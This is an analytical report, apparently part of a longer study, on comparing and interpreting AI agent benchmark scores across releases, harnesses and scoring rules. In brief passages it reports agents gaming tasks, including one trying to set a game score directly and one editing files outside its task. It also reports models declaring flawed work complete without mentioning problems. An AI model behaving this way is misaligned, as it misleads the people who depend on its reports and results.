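*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han et al., 2026) takes its tasks from projects that professionals had already completed, in fields from radiology to manufacturing. The floor effect is even clearer in its hardest tier, where every agent passed either none of the 38 tasks or one (2.6%). OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, passed 38.1% of the easiest tier, 22.7% of the middle tier and none of the hardest.

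Partial credit helped only a little here, and average scores on the hardest tier still ranged from 0% to 12.8%. One reason is that many graders have a gate, a condition the agent must meet to earn any credit. In a machining task, for example, a cutting path that would cause a collision scores 0, even if the finished part would have almost the right shape. That rule is reasonable for a workshop, but it means an agent can do a lot of competent work and still score 0.

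The five-hour limit per task explains very little of the result. Only 6.4% of attempts in the hardest tier reached the limit. If those attempts had scored as well as the others, the average would have risen by less than half a point.

Sun and colleagues also had language models classify the failures of Claude Opus 4.7. A wrong approach accounted for 47% of them, poor understanding for 31% and poor execution for 22%. They conclude that a lack of domain knowledge is the main bottleneck, but only 25% of the failures were in that category. Another 30% were wrong strategies, which the classification instructions separated from a lack of domain knowledge.

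The classification had no category for a faulty task or grader, so the models would have had to attribute any failure caused by one to the agent.

### How far the scores have risen

Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly. The OSWorld 2.0 results below come from Snorkel AI's leaderboard and Steel.dev, which tracks published scores for AI agents. The results come from different releases and settings, so small differences between rows mean little.

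| System | Source of the result | Strict score | Partial score | Average credit on unfinished tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Leaderboard | 39.3% | 69.6% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
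| Claude Opus 5, newer release | Leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline tasks only | not given | 69.2% | unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, offline tasks only | not given | 70.5% | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | not given | 72.6% | unknown |

The best strict score more than doubled between June and December 2026. Average credit on unfinished tasks also rose, from 43% to around 60%, even though the tasks left unfinished were mostly harder. When an agent improves, it tends to complete the tasks it had nearly finished before, and those drop out of this average.

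On Agents' Last Exam, the best pass rate in June was 24.0%, from Codex with GPT-5.5. By December, Snorkel AI's site listed version 1.1 pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4. These are strict scores for the whole benchmark, and the hardest tier made up only a quarter of the original public tasks, so an agent could reach 47.5% without passing any task in that tier.

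OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a higher figure for Agents' Last Exam, 59.3%, but doesn't specify the metric. The figure is probably an average score with partial credit, since the later GPT-6.2 Astra has a pass rate of only 47.5%. In June, the agent with the best average score, 45.8%, passed only 23.0% of the tasks.

### When strict and partial scores share a scale

Partial and strict scores are both percentages, and people often call both "the OSWorld 2.0 score". When GPT-5.6 Sol launched, it had a published partial score of 62.6% but no strict score. In July 2026, a tracker ranked that 62.6% above Opus 4.8's strict score of 20.6%, which made Sol look three times as good. Sol's actual lead was about eight points on partial scores, and about seven on strict scores once Snorkel AI had tested it.

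A month later, the same confusion affected a claim about real work. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes the company's agent Sai as having a 73% "success rate" on OSWorld 2.0. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) took this to mean that Sai could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human intervention, and discussed what the other 27% would cost a business.

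But the 73% was a partial score. Steel.dev lists Sai's strict score, which counts only finished tasks, as 28.25%. A company that planned for people to step in on 27% of jobs would have needed them on about 72%. Simular's October update gave both scores, 77.3% partial and 41.7% strict, for a newer release.

Organisations choose different headline numbers. XLANG Lab and Epoch AI both lead with the strict score. XLANG Lab designed the benchmark to measure whole workflows, and Epoch AI explains that even the best models score low because they must finish the entire workflow. Anthropic reported both the strict and partial scores for Fable 5.1. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses the partial score without giving a reason. It labels the metric in the results table but not in the main text, which describes the model as "scoring 72.6%".

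Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) also lists partial scores, and Steel.dev ranks systems by them. Steel.dev argues that partial scores separate systems much better when strict scores are low, and notes that OpenAI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's result as a partial score. Partial scores do separate agents of very different ability better. At launch, Sonnet 4.6 with maximum reasoning was 19 points ahead of MiniMax M3 on partial credit but only four tasks ahead on the strict score. They separate agents less well near the top, where four launch configurations had partial scores between 48.9% and 49.5% but strict scores ranging from 13.0% to 18.5%.

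Sai had a partial score of 73.0% and a strict score of 28%, while Muse Spark 1.3 had a partial score of 69.6% and a strict score of 39%. GPT-6 Astra, with a partial score of 72.6%, could therefore have finished a quarter of its tasks or nearly half.

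## Comparing scores across releases, settings and dates

Two scores that use the same metric can still be impossible to compare. Claude Opus 5 has at least five published partial scores on OSWorld 2.0.

| Partial score | Strict score | Who ran it | Tasks and grading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI | version not stated |
| 70.2% | 34.7% | XLANG Lab, for the official leaderboard | August release, offline tasks only |
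| 70.6% | not given | Anthropic | probably the June release |
| 75.4% | 39.6% | Anthropic | August release with later fixes |
| 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | probably a newer release |

The 70.2% appears in the results table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, and Zhu and colleagues give the matching strict score. The 70.6% comes from the Opus 5 system card (a technical report that accompanies a new model), where Anthropic calls it a "first-attempt success rate", although it is a partial score. Anthropic didn't name the release, but Opus 5 was already on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard on 7 August, the day before the August release. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard has two identically labelled entries for Opus 5 at maximum effort, 68.3% and 77.7%.

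These differences are large compared with the gaps between models. The scores for Opus 5 alone span more than nine points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists scores 2.5 points apart for three models tested under the same conditions: Fable 5 (72.9%), Opus 5 (75.4%) and Fable 5.1 (77.9%). In OpenAI's table, Astra is 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5.

Anthropic's new model, Fable 5.1, scored 77.9% on the revised tasks, 7.3 points above the 70.6% already published for Opus 5. Because Anthropic also reran Opus 5, we know that about 4.8 of those points came from changes to the benchmark and how Anthropic ran it, and only 2.5 from the better model. If Anthropic had tested only Fable 5.1, readers would have seen an improvement of 7.3 points.

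To attribute a difference in scores to the models, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same: the tasks, graders, computer environment, harness, step budget, reasoning effort, number of runs, and treatment of refusals.

### Tasks and graders

XLANG Lab ran all its launch tests on the release of 24 June 2026. The next release, dated 8 August, changed tasks and grading, according to Steel.dev. Anthropic got its 75.4% on the August release with later fixes by XLANG Lab, plus corrections to setup and grading scripts that Anthropic had reported to the lab. Anthropic's system card doesn't list the individual changes. "The August release" can therefore mean at least two versions of the benchmark. OpenAI specifies in a footnote that its figures for Claude don't use Anthropic's modified tasks and grading.

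OpenAI also used only the offline subset, the 82 of the 108 tasks that work without internet access. The subset should give more repeatable results because no live website can change between runs. It may also be slightly easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on the August offline subset, compared with 62.6% when it launched. But the launch score came before the August release, so the changes to the tasks could explain the difference just as well.

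A new release may not raise every model's score by the same amount, so adding a fixed number of points to old scores may not convert them accurately to the new scale. Between the two Anthropic system cards, Opus 5 gained 4.8 points and Fable 5 gained 6.8, from 66.1% to 72.9%, which narrowed the gap between them from 4.5 points to 2.5. Some of this may be due to luck or a difference in how often Fable 5's safeguards stopped it, but a fixed conversion could still be wrong by as much as the gap between two models.

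Strict scores may be even more sensitive to repairs, because one faulty checkpoint is enough to fail a task. Muse Spark 1.3 has partial scores of 66.9% from Meta and 69.6% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which are fairly close. Its strict scores are 32.0% and 39.3%. (Meta also used its own harness, so the graders may not be responsible for the whole difference.)

Scores from different releases are easy to mix by accident. Zhu and colleagues put their results under a heading for the 82 offline tasks, but the table includes XLANG Lab's launch scores for Opus 4.8 (54.8%) and Kimi K2.6 (22.1%), which come from all 108 tasks in the June release. They mention that most of the baselines come from other organisations' reports, but a reader who looks only at the table would assume that every model did the same tasks.

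The choice of model judge probably matters less for the partial score, because less than 12% of the credit depends on model judges. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. If two judges disagreed on 8% of that credit, always in the same direction, the partial score would change by less than one point.

Changes to grading code can have similarly small effects. On the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of document tasks for law firms, Anthropic corrected how its grader displayed tracked changes in Word files and recovered answers that had been cut off. It estimated that these fixes raised strict scores by 0.5 to 1 point for any model. That gain is small in absolute terms but larger relative to Opus 5's completion rate of 23.6%.

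### Environment and harness

The environment includes everything the agent works on that isn't part of the task, such as the screen resolution, the speed of the machine and the network connection. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a three-second pause after every action and a proxy that makes web traffic appear to come from a home connection. Nobody has published a measurement of either setting's effect on the score. The pause could matter in the few tasks where the screen keeps changing, such as the hotel booking with the moving advertisement.

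The cosmetic desktop changes that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried on the original OSWorld lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success rate by 2.7 points.

The harness can have a bigger effect. In XLANG Lab's launch results, allowing several actions per step instead of one raised Opus 4.8's partial score by 5.5 points. The same change barely affected Opus 4.7's partial score but raised its strict score by 4.3 points. A harness change can therefore raise one model's score more than another's, or raise a model's score on only one metric.

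Zhu and colleagues changed much more. Their harness uses one model, GLM-5.3, to do the work and another, Kimi K3, to check it and set practice exercises. It scored 72.0% on the offline tasks without practice, and 79.0% with the same models after the agents had practised and saved notes. The practice included attempts at the test tasks themselves, so the higher score doesn't show how the system would do on a task it hadn't seen before. Comparing the 79.0% with Astra's 72.6% shows what practice can add, but it is weak evidence of which model is better.

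The format in which the harness supplies information also affects scores. OfficeQA Pro is a set of questions about old US Treasury documents. Databricks, which made the benchmark, gave Fable 5 the documents as images and reported a score of 57.9%. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 67.1% when Anthropic gave it the extracted text.

### Step budget and reasoning effort

Yutori lists partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 at three step budgets. Navigator n2 is Yutori's own model.

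| Model | Actions per step | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 46.7% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Navigator n2 | several | 45.5% | 62.0% | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 20.3% | 39.8% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 20.0% | 35.8% | 41.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | one | 8.2% | 16.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | one | 7.1% | 14.4% | 22.1% |

GPT-5.5 is 26 points ahead of Opus 4.7 at 150 steps, but the two are practically tied at 500. Opus 4.7 with 150 steps scores slightly lower than MiniMax M3 with 500, although Opus is far ahead when both have the same number of steps.

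GPT-5.5 barely improves with a higher step limit because it rarely needs the extra steps. With a limit of 500, it averaged 95 steps per task, while Opus 4.7 averaged 318, partly because GPT-5.5 could send several actions in one step and Opus could not in these runs.

A 500-step limit allows different amounts of work in different harnesses. When Opus 4.8 could send several actions at once, it used 103 steps per task but made 482 tool calls, or nearly five per step. With one action per step, it made 191 calls. A limit on actions, time or money would affect the two set-ups differently. OpenAI reported time as well as the score. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75.

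Kimi K2.6 gained 7.3 points when its step limit rose from 150 to 300 and another 7.7 when the limit rose to 500. It would probably have improved further with more steps, so its score at 500 partly reflects the limit.

Reasoning effort can affect scores as much as a new generation of models. Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at low effort, with partial scores of 54.9% and 59.1%, and twice at maximum effort, with the scores of 68.3% and 77.7% mentioned earlier. The labels don't show which low-effort entry corresponds to which maximum-effort one, but even with the closest pair, 59.1% and 68.3%, the extra effort added about nine points.

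More effort doesn't always raise a model's score, though. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it sometimes made small changes to files outside the task, which the grader penalised. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting, which avoids choosing a setting that suits one model and not another. But a model tested at five settings then has an advantage over one tested at a single setting.

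### Runs, refusals and attempts that never started

XLANG Lab ran each launch configuration once, and Anthropic averaged five runs. An average of five is a better estimate, but it shouldn't be systematically higher or lower than a single run. Reporting the best of several runs raises the score, and Google reported the best of three for Gemini 4 Argon.

When settings are similar, different organisations often get similar results. OpenAI's launch score for GPT-5.6 Sol was 62.6%, and Snorkel AI measured 62.7%. XLANG Lab measured 54.8% for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported 55.7%. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, where Fable 5 scored 44.5% on the public leaderboard with five attempts per task and 42.0% in Anthropic's tests with fifteen.

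Refusals also make scores harder to compare, because the evaluator has to decide what the score should measure. Anthropic's safeguards can stop Fable 5 from answering questions that touch on areas such as biology or cybersecurity. The evaluator can count the refusal as a failure, let a weaker model answer instead, or leave the question out.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how much the scoring of refusals can matter. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 at 93.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.6% and fell from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, which has fewer questions of this kind, the same change lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

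On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did by itself, and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of those same tasks. Because both scores cover the same tasks, they fairly compare what the two models can do when neither refuses. If every task with an intervention had counted as a failure, Fable 5's overall pass rate would have been about 15%. The 22.8% figure is more useful for estimating the model's ability, and the 15% figure is more useful for deciding whether to buy it.

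On OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 a zero for every task in which the safeguards intervened. It doesn't report how many tasks were affected. Each task is worth 0.93 points, so interventions in three tasks could have lowered Fable 5.1's score by up to 2.8 points, which is more than its lead over Opus 5.

Sometimes an attempt fails before the model does anything. Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 office and business tasks, with three attempts at each. On its public leaderboard, 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 attempts had no recorded actions but still counted as failures. Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% in Anthropic's own test and 76.2% on the leaderboard, and Anthropic attributes the gap to these empty attempts. Excluding them would raise the leaderboard score to about 78.9%, which would close most of the gap.

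Something similar may have affected the highest score for Opus 5. A strict score of 44.33% on 108 tasks would mean that the agent finished 47.9 tasks, which is impossible in one run, but 43 out of 97 gives 44.33%. Several other entries follow the same pattern. For example, 31.43% matches 33 out of 105. Snorkel AI's page doesn't mention missing tasks, but evaluators probably left some out. If the 11 missing tasks had counted as failures, the strict score would have been 39.8%, almost the same as Anthropic's 39.6%, and the partial score would have dropped from 77.7% to about 70%.

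Leaving a task out of the score is reasonable if the virtual machine crashed on its own, but not if the agent caused the crash. Even when leaving tasks out is reasonable, the remaining tasks may be easier than the full set, so the number of missing tasks should appear next to the score.

### Repairing a benchmark without losing its history

When a benchmark's developers correct a faulty grader, new scores become more accurate but harder to compare with old ones. The original OSWorld has had this problem for years, and Epoch AI considers comparisons of its scores over time "of uncertain value" because the benchmark's instructions keep changing.

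Repairs can also unintentionally favour particular models. Developers tend to look for grading errors in their own models' failed attempts, because undeserved failures annoy them and undeserved passes are easy to miss. A correction applies to every model, but errors that affect a competitor's model may go unnoticed. But on BenchCAD, a benchmark in which models write code for mechanical parts, Anthropic made the grader accept a valid form of answer after noticing that it was rejecting work by GPT-5.5, a competitor's model.

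One remedy is to freeze each release. Toolathlon's developers published a final version in June 2026, and Anthropic left its few known grading errors uncorrected, arguing that they affect all models equally. That is sensible for comparing models if the errors do affect them equally. However, an error that rejects an unusual but correct method will mostly hurt the models that use it. Tasks that depend on live websites cannot be frozen.

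Another approach is to rerun the old models. XLANG Lab did this after repairing OSWorld in July 2025, and Anthropic did it for Opus 5 and Fable 5. This gives the clearest comparison, but it is expensive. Opus 4.8 with several actions per step cost about $72 per task on OSWorld 2.0, so one run of the benchmark costs around $7,800 and five runs around $39,000. The old models also have to be available, and companies withdraw models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for a time in 2026.

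If only the graders have changed, an evaluator who saved each computer's final state can apply the new graders to the old attempts instead of running the agents again. Screenshots and logs usually aren't enough, because a grader may need to open the finished file or read a website's database.

A cheaper option is to test a few models on both the old and new versions and use their scores to connect the two scales. Yutori's table lists Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, but these scores come from different versions and can't be compared directly. Opus 5 was tested on both versions. Fable 5.1 beat it by 2.5 points on one, and Astra beat it by 2.4 points on the other, which suggests that Fable 5.1 and Astra are about equally good.

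That estimate could easily be off by a couple of points, since Opus 5 and Fable 5 gained different amounts from the revised benchmark. Several connecting models of different strengths, preferably from different companies, would make it more reliable.

The most practical policy is probably to collect repairs into occasional dated releases, keep the old releases available, and publish results on both old and new for the models used to link them. Small fixes can wait for the next release, but an error that makes a task impossible shouldn't. Evaluators can drop that task from both releases and recalculate the scores.

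Recalculating a score requires the result for each task, not just the average. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* page has 1,835 such results for eight models under different settings. Results like these could show how the June models did on the 82 offline tasks alone, and therefore how much of the later increase came from dropping the other 26.

### What to publish with a score

The table below shows how much a reader can find out about two of the scores for Opus 5.

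| Detail | Anthropic's 75.4% | The 70.2% in OpenAI's table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metric | partial, with the strict score alongside | partial |
| Tasks | August release with later fixes | August release, offline subset |
| Graders | corrected scripts, Opus 4.8 as judge | official grading |
| Environment | Ubuntu at 1080p | official settings |
| Actions per step | not stated | not stated |
| Step budget | 500 | official settings |
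| Reasoning effort | maximum | best result at any setting |
| Runs | average of five | not stated |
| Refusals and crashes | not stated for Opus 5 | not stated |

For scores to be comparable, evaluators should report the test date and the exact model version along with all of these details. "Official settings" is enough only if it refers to a fixed version that readers can look up. Evaluators should also publish any changes they made to the tasks and the result of every attempt, including those that crashed, so that readers can compare two scores by recalculating them on the tasks they share.

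## Recognising a ceiling and choosing what to do about it

Careful reporting makes scores comparable, but it can't help if the tasks have become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks, defines saturation as the point where a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models. A saturated benchmark may still separate a weak model from a strong one.

The most visible sign of a ceiling is that the top scores bunch together. In Yutori's August 2026 copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, the best four single models score between 80.4% and 86.0%. That 5.6-point range is smaller than the 7.4-point gap that can be reliably detected from two separate runs. But scores can also bunch well below the maximum, as four partial scores near 49% did when OSWorld 2.0 launched.

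The tasks that the leaders still fail are more informative. If removing two or three tasks changes the order of the top models, the benchmark doesn't reliably rank them. If most of the remaining failures are on bad tasks, as they probably are for an agent that scores 85% on OSWorld, a higher score may only mean that the agent has learned to satisfy faulty graders.

It also helps to count the tasks that at least one agent has solved, which Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard uses as an indicator of saturation. Suppose the best agent scores 85%. If the agents together have solved 87% of the tasks, little is left to gain. If they have solved 98%, the best agent still fails many tasks that others have solved. Lucky passes and lax graders inflate this count, so it is only a rough guide.

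By these signs OSWorld-Verified is close to saturation, though people disagree about whether it is already saturated. *OSWorld 2.0* describes frontier agents as saturated at 79 to 83% on the original benchmark, while Stanford AIMS Lab lists OSWorld as not saturated. An agentic framework that can write code reached 90.2% in July 2026, so scores above those of the best single models were still possible.

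### Why 72% was never the ceiling

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) notes that frontier agents had scored above 85% by July 2026, well above the human testers' 72.36%. Agents could beat the human score because the ceiling is the share of tasks that a good enough attempt can pass, and the testers fell short of it. For example, a student who couldn't find the right menu in an unfamiliar image editor failed a task that another student might have passed.

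The ceiling is at least as high as the human score, since people completed 267 of the 369 tasks, or about 72%. Repeated attempts by an agent can raise that minimum. Agent S3 succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 78% of the tasks.

Beating people on one benchmark also doesn't mean beating them on similar work elsewhere. *OS-Omni* (2026) has 300 long tasks on desktop computers, phones and websites. Three frontier models outscored people on Linux, the system that OSWorld uses. But the best model results were 25.6 points below the human score on macOS and 33.5 points below it on iOS.

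### A benchmark that models saturated before its release

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, set out to build a benchmark of office work in a browser. The best models got nearly full marks, so the company published its findings instead, in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026).

The 52 main tasks take place in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The model gets a short brief and some files, edits the files, and saves them. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and each has a two-hour limit.

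The model can take screenshots, click, type and scroll, but it can't open the files directly or read an accessibility tree. Office draws much of its interface as an image, so the model also can't get a spreadsheet's contents from the page's code and has to read them off the screen.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Nearly all of their lost points came from two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, which both require following a drawn line.

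| Model | All 52 tasks | Without the two line tasks | Share of lost points from the two tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% | all |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% | over 90% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% | over 80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% | over 80% |

The order of the top four therefore depends on how well they follow a line, which is a very small part of office work.

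Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder by revising them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and expanding the parts that had caused failures. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

Searching for failures tends to turn up bad tasks. Suppose a team writes 1,000 candidate tasks, 50 of which are impossible, and a model passes 98% of the others. If the team keeps only the tasks that the model fails, it will have 50 impossible tasks and 19 sound ones.

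The remaining failures in the office benchmark seem genuine, however. When the models worked on the same files with code instead of a browser, the top ones scored 2 to 3 points higher, close to 100%, so nearly all the credit was available. Five models, including Opus 5.5 and Terra, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited.

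The models rarely flagged these mistakes. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done and mentioned no limitation. Trying again wouldn't always have helped, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses came from items they got wrong on every attempt.

### Is computer use solved?

Five months earlier, Steelman Labs, a start-up developing its own computer-use models, had argued the opposite in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). It cited the best strict score on OSWorld 2.0 at the time, 20.6%, and a best result of 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam.

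The 77-point difference between 98% and 20.6% comes partly from the date, partly from the scoring rule and partly from the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's later strict score of 41.7% on OSWorld 2.0 accounts for about 21 points, though it was on a revised release. Its partial score was 77.9%, so the partial credit that Artificial Analysis used accounts for another 36. The remaining 20 points, from 77.9% to 98%, come mostly from the tasks. The split would change if these differences were calculated in another order, and the models aren't the same, but no single cause explains the disagreement.

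Stricter scoring would barely change the office result for Opus 5.5. It got full marks on 50 tasks, so its strict score would be about 96%. Terra's strict score might be lower, because its small errors could be spread over several tasks.

Steelman Labs also argues that agents mostly avoid the graphical interface because they can't use it as well as people do. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite by reading the website's source code and sending the reservation straight to its server. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that 78% of GPT-5.5's activity consisted of code, server requests and direct file changes. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its activity about equally between those methods and the graphical interface.

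The office study answers much of this, at least for office software. Its models could work only through the interface and still did almost everything correctly. The study also contradicts the start-up's claim that direct clicking would be cheaper. A Terra attempt cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code, while an Opus attempt cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code, so an agent that writes a script may simply have chosen the better method.

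But some shortcuts aren't legitimate. In a task that involved playing a game, Opus 4.7 tried to set the score directly instead of earning it. Office applications wait for input, unlike the games in WebGames, a benchmark that requires the reaction time and motor control of an ordinary website user. Steelman Labs reports a human success rate of over 95% on WebGames, with models far behind.

Long tasks can also go wrong even when every click works. In *OS-Omni*, one agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left one out. The evidence supports the claim that the best models have nearly solved short office jobs in a browser, but not computer use in general.

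### What to do with a saturated benchmark

| Response | What it preserves | What it loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write harder tasks | A score that people can read as finished work | Continuity with the old scores |
| Give stricter credit | The same tasks, and often the old attempts | Tolerance of small grading errors |
| Score cost or time | The tasks and the old scores | Stability, because prices and hardware change |
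| Link many benchmarks on one scale | Continuity when single benchmarks saturate | A direct meaning in terms of tasks |
| Measure the length of tasks completed | Continuity and a familiar unit | Accuracy where length doesn't predict difficulty |

XLANG Lab wrote harder tasks for OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 48 times as long as in OSWorld. The new benchmark has room to measure progress, but it has fewer tasks and each run costs much more.

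Good long tasks are also hard to find. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of those in *OSWorld 2.0*. Interviews with professionals gave good ideas but cost too much to use widely, and few questionnaire responses were usable. Tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic files or combined unrelated operations.

Giving credit more strictly takes less work, and Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), developed by Google DeepMind, shows one way to do it. It has 200 tasks involving files such as architectural drawings and clinical scans. Each task has about 70 weighted criteria, divided into basic checks that models should pass and harder ones that should separate strong models. Only the harder ones count toward the headline score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53% on this benchmark, compared with 98% on the browser tasks. Much of that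 difference surely comes from the tasks themselves, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the stricter rule.

Stricter credit only helps if agents leave tasks partly done. On the browser tasks, it would lower Opus 5.5's score by about two points, which wouldn't be enough to make the benchmark useful again.

### Which OSWorld 2.0 score will reach its ceiling first?

When Anthropic tested its models on the same release, Fable 5 had a partial score of 72.9% and Fable 5.1 had 77.9%. Vellum, a software company, gives their strict scores as 36.1% and 41.7%.

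The partial score is already closer to its maximum than the strict score is, and its maximum is also higher. If a tenth of the tasks each have one checkpoint that no agent can pass, the highest possible strict score is 90%. With 27 equally weighted checkpoints per task, the highest possible partial score is 99.6%.

The partial score can still separate Fable 5.1 from Fable 5 about as well as the strict score, and perhaps better. Fable 5.1 leads by 5.0 points on the partial score and 5.6 on the strict one. For a single run, the standard error of Fable 5.1's partial score would be between 1.8 and 4.0 points, depending on how credit is spread over the unfinished tasks, compared with 4.7 for its strict score.

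That will change near the top. An unfinished task has to miss at least one checkpoint, so with 27 equal checkpoints per task and P and S written as fractions,

S ≥ 1 − 27(1 − P)

where P is the partial score and S the strict score. At a partial score of 98%, the strict score could be as low as 46%. At 99% it has to be at least 73%. The strict score may thus have a long way to rise when the partial score has almost stopped moving.

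There were early signs of this at launch. Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and earned only about 5 more points of partial credit, but its strict score was 20.6%, compared with 13% for GPT-5.5. If a benchmark's developers publish both scores from the start, they can change the headline score later without losing the history.

### Scoring cost and time

When several models can do the same work, users may care more about cost. Opus 5.5 and Terra both score 98% on the office tasks, but an Opus attempt costs 17 times as much. Artificial Analysis estimates that it also takes longer, at 7.8 minutes compared with 1.9 for Terra. These estimates divide output tokens by the model's usual speed, so they leave out time spent waiting for Office to respond.

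Time is worth reporting before saturation too, as OpenAI did for Astra on OSWorld 2.0.

Cost and time measure something different from the original benchmark. If a company halves its prices, the cost per task halves even though the model hasn't improved. Cost and time are best reported in separate columns beside the score, because readers couldn't tell a better agent from a cheaper one if all three were combined into one number.

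### Linking benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks so that it can compare models over periods long enough for single benchmarks to saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which gives each model one ability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability.

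The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the response curve from earlier, applied to whole benchmarks and with a slope added. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4 but differ in slope. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallow slope and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steep slope.

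Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the published scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A small example with computer-use scores shows how this works. If MiniMax M3's ability is set at 0 and Claude Opus 4.8's at 10, their scores determine the difficulty and slope of OSWorld-Verified (difficulty −21.7, slope 0.051) and of the partial score on OSWorld 2.0 (difficulty 10.2, slope 0.122). Any other model's score on either benchmark can then be converted into an ability. If a single number is enough to describe a model, both benchmarks should give it roughly the same ability. The OSWorld 2.0 scores below are for agents that sent one action per step.

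| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Ability | OSWorld 2.0, partial | Ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 0 (fixed) | 22.3% | 0 (fixed) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | −2.1 | 22.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 73.3% | −1.9 | 21.5% | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | −3.1 | 41.5% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 10 (fixed) | 49.3% | 10 (fixed) |

The assumption works for Kimi and Qwen, because luck alone could shift an ability estimated from OSWorld-Verified by two or three points. It fails for Sonnet, which is the weakest of the five models on OSWorld-Verified but close to Opus on OSWorld 2.0. Sonnet's OSWorld 2.0 score came from running it at maximum reasoning effort, but using its medium-effort score (33.9%) only lowers its estimated ability on that benchmark to 4.8. Long tasks may require a skill that short ones don't, or the other models' training may have suited OSWorld-Verified's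 short tasks unusually well.

With 41 benchmarks, one such disagreement has less influence, and the index treats it as noise. The average is more stable as a result, but it can hide that a model is much better at one sort of work than another.

The index can also run out of useful data. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are little help in measuring ability. A model that got 98% on everything wouldn't get a rating, so the index still needs new, hard benchmarks.

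Equal steps on the scale needn't be equal improvements either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has units like degrees Celsius, where each step is the same amount. So even if the index rises from 150 to 160 as quickly as it rose from 140 to 150, that doesn't show that progress was equally fast. A high position on the index also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the index's two leading models both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

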